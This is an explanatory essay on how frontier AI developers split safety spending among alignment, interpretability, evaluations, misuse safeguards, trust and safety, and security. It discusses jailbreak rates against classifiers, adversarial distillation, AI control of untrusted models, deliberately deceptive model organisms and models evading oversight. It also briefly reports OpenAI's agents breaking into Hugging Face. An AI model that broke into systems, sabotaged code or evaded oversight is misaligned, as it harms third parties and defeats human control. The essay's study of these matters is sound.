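# How frontier AI developers divide their safety work

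## The five kinds of safety work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The large developers all pay people to keep their models from causing harm, but they do not all pay for the same things. A developer's safety portfolio is the set of safety activities it pays for and the share of its safety spending that each receives, so two companies with equal safety budgets can have very different portfolios.

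The comparison centers on four companies. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own language models, and has released several for anyone to download. Where useful, the comparison also includes Microsoft and Amazon, which run large cloud businesses and also train models; Nvidia, which sells chips for AI; and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

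### What the work consists of

Alignment research is work on making a model pursue what its developers intend, even when people cannot easily check its work. Interpretability, a closely related field, is the study of a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. To produce an answer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. An interpretability researcher might find a pattern of activations, called a feature, that appears whenever the text concerns deception. She then strengthens or suppresses the pattern and checks whether the model's answers change. If they do, the pattern probably helps produce them.

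Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. A tester might recruit people with basic scientific training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and ask both groups to plan one step of a weapons task. Experts then grade the plans. The difference between the two groups' grades shows the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls capability evaluation the dominant method of measuring such risks.

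Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help. They include training a model to refuse, monitoring accounts, restricting access, and running classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful text. An engineer who works on safeguards may spend the day running a classifier and sorting its false alarms from its correct flags.

Trust and safety covers everyday harms in products, such as abuse, child safety, self-harm and deceptive content. Social media companies call it content integrity. A specialist in this field, perhaps with clinical training, might read conversations in which users mention hurting themselves, write guidance on how the chatbot should answer, and decide when it should show a crisis line. Unlike people who work on catastrophic risks, she can learn from cases that have already happened. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah,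 Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, gives this difference as the reason for treating severe harms separately.

Security work protects model weights, research secrets and internal systems from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks. In October 2024, Anthropic described how its security team planned to guard them. More than one person would have to approve access, the access would expire, and fake weights would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them.

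### One model from training to release

Suppose a company is training a new model. Researchers first remove some hazardous material from the training data so that the model is less likely to learn it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, counts this among the useful techniques, though it is prone to errors and hard to do at scale. Once the model has learned to predict text, alignment researchers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers examine what it has learned, hoping to catch problems such as a model that gives wrong answers in a form its human graders will accept. Outsiders can also take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that researchers from the company Goodfire would work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training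 runs. The security team also works during training, because partly trained weights are worth stealing too.

Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, treats this internal use as a separate stage. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, during research, then tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely during internal use. A model that writes a company's code could sabotage that code or interfere with the training of its successor, so alignment staff test how it behaves and security staff keep records of what it does.

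The evaluation team tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, because a thief who copied the weights would face no safeguards either. These tests prevent nothing by themselves. In Shah and colleagues' scheme, a company uses them to determine whether it needs safeguards. It then uses red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards, to determine whether they are good enough.

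Suppose the imagined model does give novices real help with a weapons task. Safeguards engineers train it to refuse such requests, add a classifier, and perhaps reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted customers. After the public release, investigators search for accounts that work together. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, points out that stopping an organised espionage campaign takes more than blocking single answers. Trust and safety staff write product rules before the launch, but most of their cases come once the public is using the model, such as a teenager in distress or a user who wants a fake intimate picture of a classmate. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has a 30 October 2026 entry for a community safety report with new protections for teenagers.

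### How a classifier works

A safeguard classifier scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, based on the user's message, the main model's answer, or both. If the score is above a cut-off the developer has chosen, the system blocks the answer or sends the exchange for closer review. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions.

Anthropic measured this trade-off for its Constitutional Classifiers. It wrote rules in ordinary language on what the model may help with (college chemistry homework) and what it may not (making certain chemical weapons agents), generated artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computing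 and led to a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless requests.

A later version works in two steps. A probe screens every exchange, which takes little computing because it reads activations that the main model has already computed. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because a flag only leads to this second check. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computing and that refusals of harmless queries ran at 0.05% over a month of real traffic. Its testers made 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one high-risk weakness. These are the company's own measurements, on its own models. OpenAI also uses a two-step design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's system, quotes OpenAI in a footnote on its first tier,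 a fast classifier that decides only whether a text concerns biology.

### Where the borders blur

Some safety work belongs in two categories, which makes it hard to count by category. Training on human feedback is the clearest example. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they liked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use it to make models both helpful and harmless, so a single training run can improve both the product and its safety. It can also damage both, since too much optimisation for approval can make a model flatter or deceive its users. A company could reasonably call the people who do this work alignment researchers or product staff, and its safety portfolio would look different depending on which label it chose.

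Classifiers raise the same difficulty. Engineers can retrain a chemical weapons classifier for ordinary moderation by replacing its rules with rules about harassment. Anthropic's probe is even harder to categorize. It grew out of interpretability research and serves as a misuse safeguard, but Anthropic published its description under the heading "Alignment". Sorting publications by the company's own labels would therefore count a weapons filter as alignment research.

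Security overlaps with alignment when the possible intruder is the model. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider and limiting its access, an approach known as AI control. Much the same tools protect the company from thieves and from a misaligned model. Security also overlaps with misuse work, because an attacker can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In adversarial distillation, someone collects a model's outputs and trains another model on them. The new model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence built largely from misuse safeguards: classifiers, adversarial testing and investigations of coordinated attempts. In one internal test, automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning of the GPT-6 Astra model 54.0% of the time under its original safeguards.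 Against GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards, they succeeded 0.2% of the time.

A company can also decide to move a risk from one category to another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy on severe risks and left it to product rules, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 it published a second policy document to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and that document covers harmful manipulation. Both changes may have made little difference to the people who work on the problem.

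### Threat models, frameworks and thresholds

A threat model describes who or what could cause which harm, by what route, and how likely that is. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to be useful. A better threat model might describe a small group with undergraduate biology that wants to use a known pathogen but fails because it lacks laboratory experience, and an AI model good enough at solving laboratory problems to make up for that lack. With this detail, a company knows which ability to test for and where a safeguard would prevent the harm.

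The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that states which safeguards each threshold requires. METR counted twelve developers with such a policy in December 2025, including all eight companies introduced above.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how exactly a developer can define its risk thresholds. In the passages that METR reproduces, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. "Critical" means a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, and it requires safeguards even during development. Meta instead sets its thresholds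 by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, a model that adds nothing to what other tools already offer would not reach the threshold, however capable it was.

Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI evaluated Astra, then unreleased, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cyberattack. That is weaker than a finding that the model had them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers had reached similar conclusions about other models in 2025 and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. So a threshold can lead developers to redirect money and staff before anyone has shown that a model crosses it.

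The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Frameworks also leave a good deal out, and they give less emphasis to harms such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. A company may employ many people to work on such harms and hardly mention them in its framework.

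### The common claim and three explanations

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not include Meta's papers, so its figures cannot establish the common claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind favour long-term alignment research while Meta and others favour content integrity. The claim sounds plausible because Meta runs social networks, but the evidence for it often does not cover both sides of the comparison.

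If the contrast is real, it may come from differences in the companies' threat models. A company that expects models to act against their makers within a few years has reason to fund alignment research, while one that worries mostly about misuse by its users has reason to fund moderation and filters. If so, we would expect companies with similar threat models to fund similar safety work, and to change what they fund when the evidence about a threat changes.

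A company's choice of safety work might instead depend on what improves its product, whom it already employs, what it can afford and what the law requires. Training on human feedback, for example, would pay for itself even at a company with no threat model. Delaney and colleagues give this view some support. They examined companies' incentives as well as their papers, and found three areas with little or no published work where they did not expect companies' incentives to invest to grow much.

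The mix of safety work visible to outsiders may also differ from the actual mix. Alignment researchers publish papers, but moderation work seldom leads to any. Security staff have good reason to say little, and Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers about its protections. A company that publishes mostly alignment research could still spend most of its safety budget on guarding model weights and running classifiers.

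## The case that threat models decide the mix

Who or what causes a harm largely settles which safety work would prevent it. Suppose an AI model plants a flaw in a bank's software. If a criminal asked for the flaw, the developer needs filters, account checks and investigators. If the model acted on its own, knowing that its developer would object, those measures miss the problem and the developer needs alignment research. If a thief stole the model's weights and used the copy, better security would have stopped him. If the model instead only gave the bank's customers bad advice about their debts, the case belongs to trust and safety.

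According to the threat-model view, this reasoning also applies to whole companies, so each puts the most safety work into guarding against what it fears most. The view is worth taking seriously because developers explain their own work in much the same way.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. They chose this over sorting by subject, such as cyberattack or loss of control, to group harms that similar measures can prevent.

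This gives them four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately has the model do harm against the developer's wishes, for example by attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. "Knowingly" here also covers a bias that training has turned into something like an instinct. A mistake is harm the model does not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting one person or one model would not have prevented the harm. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights.

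Google DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because no adversary is working against the developer, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing and staged release should work well. They point out that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They set structural risks aside because each one often needs its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

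Only the argument about mistakes rests on how likely the harm is. Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category but leave them out because a developer can do little about them. The threat-model view therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that a company funds work on the threats it fears and thinks it can reduce. This makes the view more realistic but less distinctive, because which threats a company can reduce depends partly on whom it employs.

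The same paper supports the view better where it connects beliefs about the future to research choices. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier stopping AI at human ability. They infer that people alone will not be able to supervise the strongest systems, so they are interested in using AI to help oversee AI. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that fit today's training methods. They also expect no huge sudden jump in ability, so they think they can test their methods on current models and correct them as they go. A company that expected AI to stall well below human ability would have much less reason to fund this programme. Still, the paper describes a research strategy without a budget, and it cannot show whether the beliefs came before the research or the researchers came first and wrote down what they believed.

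### The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a plan of work. It has four headings: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The first three correspond to attackers who steal or tamper with models, people who use them dangerously, and models that cause harm on their own. The 5 May 2026 version lists seven goals, with target dates from July 2026 to July 2027.

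For security, the company planned "moonshot" research on unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers, and many ordinary improvements across its systems. For safeguards, it wanted an internal red team that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for working jailbreaks, and a system that investigates coordinated attacks with little or no human help. For alignment, staff would check training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants the model to have. They would also assess the model's behaviour with help from interpretability research, and test their methods on deliberately misaligned models. For policy, the company planned to propose regulation that becomes stricter as risk grows. The last goal, which spanned these areas, was to keep central records of all critical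 AI development and have an AI system search them for suspicious conduct by employees or other models.

Anthropic chose many of these goals because they need cooperation between departments, and it hoped that a public deadline would force that cooperation. Research that one team can do by itself needs no such push, so the count of goals (two for security, two for safeguards and one for alignment) does not show even roughly how the company divides its safety work. In May 2026 it dropped data retention from the page while a major project on it was under way, because it thought another deadline would not help.

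Anthropic's plans also show that one threat can require nearly every kind of safety work, rather than just one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, matches planned measures to capability thresholds. For a model that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons, it lists classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security controls. For a model that can automate the work of top research teams, it lists moonshot security, central records, alignment assessments and better red-teaming, and these measures make up most of the Roadmap. Both lists include security, so a large security budget does not show whether a company fears spies, terrorists or its own model.

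### Nearly the same list

If threat models decide the mix, companies with different mixes should publish different lists of threats. METR compared twelve frontier safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that they had much in common. All twelve included measures to prevent dangerous use of a released model, and eleven included protection for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

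Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threat models. Some companies also covered persuasion, models that copy themselves to other servers, or models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, was unusual in listing child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code.

Several companies have revised their lists since METR compared them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first framework, and xAI (2026) issued a new one on 30 June. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, relates its practices to the law. The table compares the domains in all of these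 documents. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattack | Harmful manipulation | Misalignment or loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No separate threshold | No | Yes, for AI in high-stakes settings | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | Not a tracked category | Yes, as self-improvement |
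| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate category |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, in one domain with AI research | Yes |
| Meta, version 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes, including mass scams | No | Yes | Within loss of control |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate category |

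All five companies cover chemical and biological weapons, and all five cover some version of misalignment or loss of control in at least one document. They disagree most clearly about manipulation. The gap for cyberattack in Anthropic's row is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic (2026) listed offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk in a June policy proposal.

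The law probably explains much of the resemblance. In December 2025, xAI (2025) listed two risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later it listed four, and a footnote credited the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of harmful manipulation matches Google DeepMind's word for word. The contents page of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes loss of control, which was missing from METR's summary of the company's earlier version. Companies that copy from the same legal template will end up with similar lists even if their own views of the risks have not changed.

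So the lists alone cannot explain why portfolios differ. They also reveal little about how well a company does the work. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade, although their frameworks share most of their domains. These grades measure quality rather than the mix, so they do not refute the threat-model view, but they do show how easy it is to add a domain to a list.

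### Evidence of different weights

A defender of the view can reply that companies list the same threats but weight them differently. This is quite plausible, but we need to measure the weights separately from the spending. It would be circular to infer from Anthropic's alignment staff that the company fears misalignment, and then use that fear to explain the staff.

Details of the frameworks offer some independent evidence. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, on a scale from the research organisation RAND in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Models that give serious help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation all get level 2+. A model that has substantially accelerated AI research gets level 3, and one that could fully automate it gets level 4. Google DeepMind reasons that whoever stole such a model could use it to reach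 the other dangerous abilities quickly. By this measure, the company is more worried about the theft of an automated researcher than of a model that helps make a biological weapon.

However, Google DeepMind's recommended security levels also take into account the drawbacks of tighter security. On cyberattack, the company grants that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects defenders to adapt and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation".

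In its April 2026 update, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds that call for earlier action on CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not on cyberattack or manipulation. This is another sign of how much weight it gives each risk. A model reaches the misalignment threshold when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new thresholds but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

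OpenAI's framework attaches different responses to different threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that High ability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and misuse safeguards. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, presumably because a model that can break into computers could also escape its developer's controls. Meta's current thresholds show less about how it weighs different threats, because it lowered them for every domain alike. The test in its first framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while the second requires safeguards before release if a model could "substantially contribute" to one.

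The sharpest contrast is between xAI and Anthropic. xAI lists loss of control as a risk but calls the exact scenarios "speculative", and it emphasizes malicious use and jailbreaks. It still measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the present risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models to be very low. But it thought that AI might fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it plans its safety work around that date. The two companies differ more over what they expect next than over how dangerous today's models are. If both companies mean what they say, Anthropic should spend a much larger share of its safety budget on alignment than xAI does.

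Statements are easy to make, so better evidence would come from choices that require a company to give something up. A company could publish the probability and expected damage it assigns to each threat, along with the staff and computing it devotes to each. Failing that, an outsider can look for cases in which two projects needed the same people. Anthropic reported one in May 2026. It postponed the first phase of its moonshot research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring a greater safety benefit. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks, one of the ideas it was exploring, would be feasible within a year or two. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows a company shifting effort for a stated safety reason. But both projects were security projects, so it does not show how Anthropic would choose between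 security and alignment.

### The unstated part of the threat model

A defender of the view could also reply that frameworks cover only severe harms, while a company's full threat model includes many others. Anthropic leaves these to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do, and to its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's wider safety practices.

Meta is the most explicit about what it excludes. Its framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring them about today without general-purpose AI. Their effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a catastrophic harm fails any of these tests, for example because it unfolds slowly, Meta leaves it to "other safety and integrity processes". A chatbot that worsens a teenager's eating disorder is much further outside the framework,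 though Meta's full threat model may still give such harm great weight.

I think this reply is right but incomplete. It also implies that outsiders can hardly see the decisive part of the threat model, so almost any portfolio could be made to fit it.

It also brings the view close to its main rival, that a developer's business decides the mix. If Meta fears harm to consumers because it serves billions of them, then its business is the underlying cause of how it divides its safety budget, and the threat model is only an intermediate step.

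Meta's list of cyber risks may reflect its experience as an owner of social networks. One of its three catastrophic outcomes is fraud on a huge scale, and the abilities it watches for include running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts. Formal methods do little to limit such influences at other companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of domains to "early research" and described no formal process. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase.

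### What the view predicts

The order of events can help separate cause from effect. If threat models decide the mix, a company should change its assessment of a threat before it moves people and money, even when its products and customers stay the same. If it hires a team first and the team's subject later appears in the framework, the staff probably shaped the threat model.

The view also predicts that companies with similar fears will have similar portfolios even when they sell different things, after allowing for what each can do. Work on a feared threat should continue even when it earns nothing and delays a release. A domain that a company lists mainly to satisfy a regulator should get little work beyond the tests and paperwork the regulator expects.

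Meta offers a good test of whether threat models decide the mix. It describes loss of control as a new section of its framework, which also commits Meta to giving its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing to do the work. If the new section reflects a real change in what Meta fears, its research on alignment and on monitoring its own models should grow from 2026 onwards. If Meta was mostly following the legal template, it will add evaluations and reports while the rest of its safety portfolio stays much the same.

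## The case that usefulness, people and resources decide the mix

A company can take a threat seriously and still do little about it, because the work would earn nothing, expose it to lawsuits or need people it cannot hire. It can also work hard on a threat it barely fears, because the same work improves its product. If these practical matters decide most of a company's safety work, the list of threats in its framework may mostly describe work it would have done anyway.

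Four practical factors could decide how a company divides its safety work: how much the work helps the product, how much the work might embarrass the company, whom the company employs, and what the company is unusually well equipped to do.

### Safety work that helps the product

Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some research private, so besides counting papers they asked what a company would gain from each kind of safety research. They considered three incentives. The first is reputation, which matters to customers and to job applicants, since good researchers may prefer a company with a good safety record. The second is regulation, including laws that companies expect as well as those already in force. The third is usefulness, which means that the research makes the company's AI systems better at what customers want them to do.

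Training on human feedback does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult someone or to produce content the law may prohibit, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Researchers developed the method for safety, but its largest benefit is usefulness. Before this training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a question with three more questions. Afterwards it tries to answer the question.

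Some research on human feedback is much further from use in a product. In debate, for example, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments while a person judges. This might help people supervise a model that knows more than they do, but it still needs years of research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that bring benefits sooner and with more certainty. We can test the usefulness explanation by looking at whether companies fund debate, because a company that mainly feared losing control of very capable models would have more reason to fund it.

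Interpretability research is harder to explain by incentives. Most customers will never notice it, though impressive results may attract technical staff. It could speed up the science behind AI and so lead to better models, but nobody knows which improvements would follow. Several governments were considering rules that would require explanations for certain automated decisions. A company that understood its own models would have an advantage under such rules, but it might also worry that its progress would encourage governments to adopt them. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the field may owe its prominence to the "values and history" of Anthropic, which produced most of the interpretability papers they found.

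Almost every incentive discourages companies from studying model organisms of misalignment. In this research, researchers deliberately train a fairly simple model to behave badly, for instance to deceive people, and then test whether safety methods remove the behaviour. The name comes from biology, where mice stand in for humans. News that a company had built a deceptive AI could alarm the public. The results could give legislators a reason for stricter rules, and a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew of a danger in its product. The company also learns little from these simple models about building better ones. Even so, Anthropic researchers pioneered this work, and Delaney and colleagues thought in 2024 that the company might continue it despite these incentives. Anthropic's Roadmap of May 2026 does include tests on deliberately misaligned models, which a fear of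 misalignment explains more easily than usefulness does.

Multi-agent safety concerns harm that arises when several AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in ways that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. If AI agents from several companies caused something similar, it might be unclear whose product was to blame. Each company's reputation would then be at less risk, and regulators would struggle to write a suitable rule. Rival developers might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. But customers want agents that cooperate well. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers that fitted this category best, but they warned that their search had missed relevant work at DeepMind, which had a team for game theory and multi-agent research.

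The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the more general problem that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on people who are not their customers. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate picture of a classmate, for example, the classmate suffers most of the harm.

The main weakness of this analysis for comparing companies is that Delaney and colleagues mostly rate incentives for AI companies in general. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all gain equally from human feedback, that helps explain why they all work on it, but not why their mixes of safety work differ. To explain that, we also need to know how their businesses differ.

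Developers may differ in how much interpretability helps their business. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their decisions, so a company that sells models to banks has more to gain from interpretability than one that earns its money from advertising. But Amodei made the remark while urging rivals to invest more in interpretability, and he may have been trying to provoke them as much as describing Anthropic's motives.

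Companies also differ in whether they sell their models to the public or to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little because it does not capture the full benefit. For example, if it pays to make its model safer for medical advice, firms that sell medical chatbots may win more patients while the supplier's income hardly rises. Tsoy studies the amount of safety investment, but these incentives could also affect the mix if suppliers leave everyday product safety to the firms that deal with the public.

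The timing of research across the field fits the usefulness explanation fairly well. *Whose Safety?* (2026) traces how the topics of safety papers changed as companies released chat models. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. We would expect these changes if research follows products, but also if it follows threats, since nobody can jailbreak a chatbot before its release. The figures cover the whole field, so they cannot show which companies changed course.

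### Harms a company would rather not study

A company might also avoid research that could hurt it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that AI companies concentrate on the model before release and neglect the harms their products cause in use. A company that found its chatbot addictive would create evidence for regulators and anyone suing it, and might lose customers. Its conversation records may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so it has good reason to keep them from outsiders.

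Strauss and colleagues point out that companies' reports on the risks of their products focus almost entirely on people who intend harm and rarely cover profitable uses that might be just as harmful. They cite lawsuits claiming that Character.AI's chatbots, which have distinct personalities, encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had become romantically attached to them. They add that Meta later allowed its own chatbots more explicit romantic role-play. In their large sample, they found no paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

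That sample included universities, which have no chatbot to protect. High-risk uses and harms made up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers, so the fear of lawsuits cannot be the only cause. Strauss and colleagues reasonably answer that outsiders lack the data, because only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. But on that account, universities and companies neglect the same topics for different reasons, and the paper counts cannot confirm either reason.

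More recently, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models, and the papers at leading AI conferences, for different kinds of harm. They found plenty on hate speech, weapons and factual errors, but very little on addiction or deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from relying on AI too much. They suggest five possible causes of this imbalance: the law, commercial incentives, how easily people can identify a harm, how quickly researchers can make progress on it, and the influence of industry on academic research. They admit that this list relies heavily on their own perception.

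Two of these causes are fairly innocent. Reviewers can easily label violent pictures, so engineers can soon train a filter. But a single answer can't show that a student is losing the habit of thinking for himself, and measuring this might mean following him across months of conversations. So companies may neglect deskilling because they don't know how to measure it, rather than because they fear the answer. To separate these explanations, we could compare two harms that are equally hard to measure, where the company profits from only one. Compulsive use would be a good candidate for the profitable one. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to encourage people to disengage, and they see no economic reason for developers to build this.

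The avoidance need not be deliberate. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that companies do some research on the harms of deployed systems, but argues that this work will always struggle to compete for support with projects that more obviously make money. A manager who turns down a study of lonely users may just prefer a project with a clearer return.

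A company could also study addiction thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models after testing and user feedback. Their evidence is about papers, so it supports the claim that companies publish little on these harms much better than the claim that they do little about them.

Besides commercial incentives, Strauss and colleagues blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, an outlook centred on existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. They trace alignment and evaluation research to philosophers who saw the model itself as the source of danger and gave great weight to unlikely catastrophes. In their view, this outlook spread through the companies and then into universities, and drew attention away from harms people already suffer. They regard the future dangers as speculative, a position that was easier to defend in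 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

Whether or not "ideology" is a fair word, this is a threat-model explanation, in which researchers work on what they most fear. Its predictions differ from those of the commercial explanation. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic should neglect the harms of their own products about equally if profit is the cause, but Anthropic should neglect them more if the cause is a preoccupation with existential risk. Strauss and colleagues name both causes but don't test one against the other.

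The avoidance argument also complicates the common claim about Meta. A company that avoids studying its own harms would probably be reluctant to investigate whether its social networks damage their users, but the law and its advertisers still give it strong reasons to remove abusive posts. Meta could therefore spend heavily on moderation and very little on finding out whether its products are addictive, even though both kinds of work count as trust and safety.

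### Founders, hiring and habit

Anthropic's interpretability research grew out of work that Chris Olah began elsewhere. According to Amodei, Olah was among the first to attempt a systematic study of what happens inside AI models, at Google and then at OpenAI. When Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they made this work central to the company and turned it towards language models. If Olah had stayed at OpenAI, Anthropic might well have had the same fears about AI but published far less interpretability research.

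Hiring can reinforce such a start, because a founder who knows a field can judge its applicants, and good early papers attract more of them. Researchers also carry their interests between employers. Jan Leike worked on AI safety at DeepMind, then helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Delaney and colleagues report that Leike planned to continue his work on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. A move like this changes the mix at two companies, even if neither has learned anything new about the threat.

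A team can also outlast its original purpose. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer AI models completely, working out all their internal computations. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this aim to work on more practical problems. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the concepts that overlap in a model's activations. It had expected classifiers built with the method to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. In hindsight, it thought it had made serious tactical errors by measuring technical accuracy instead of whether the method helped with a real task.

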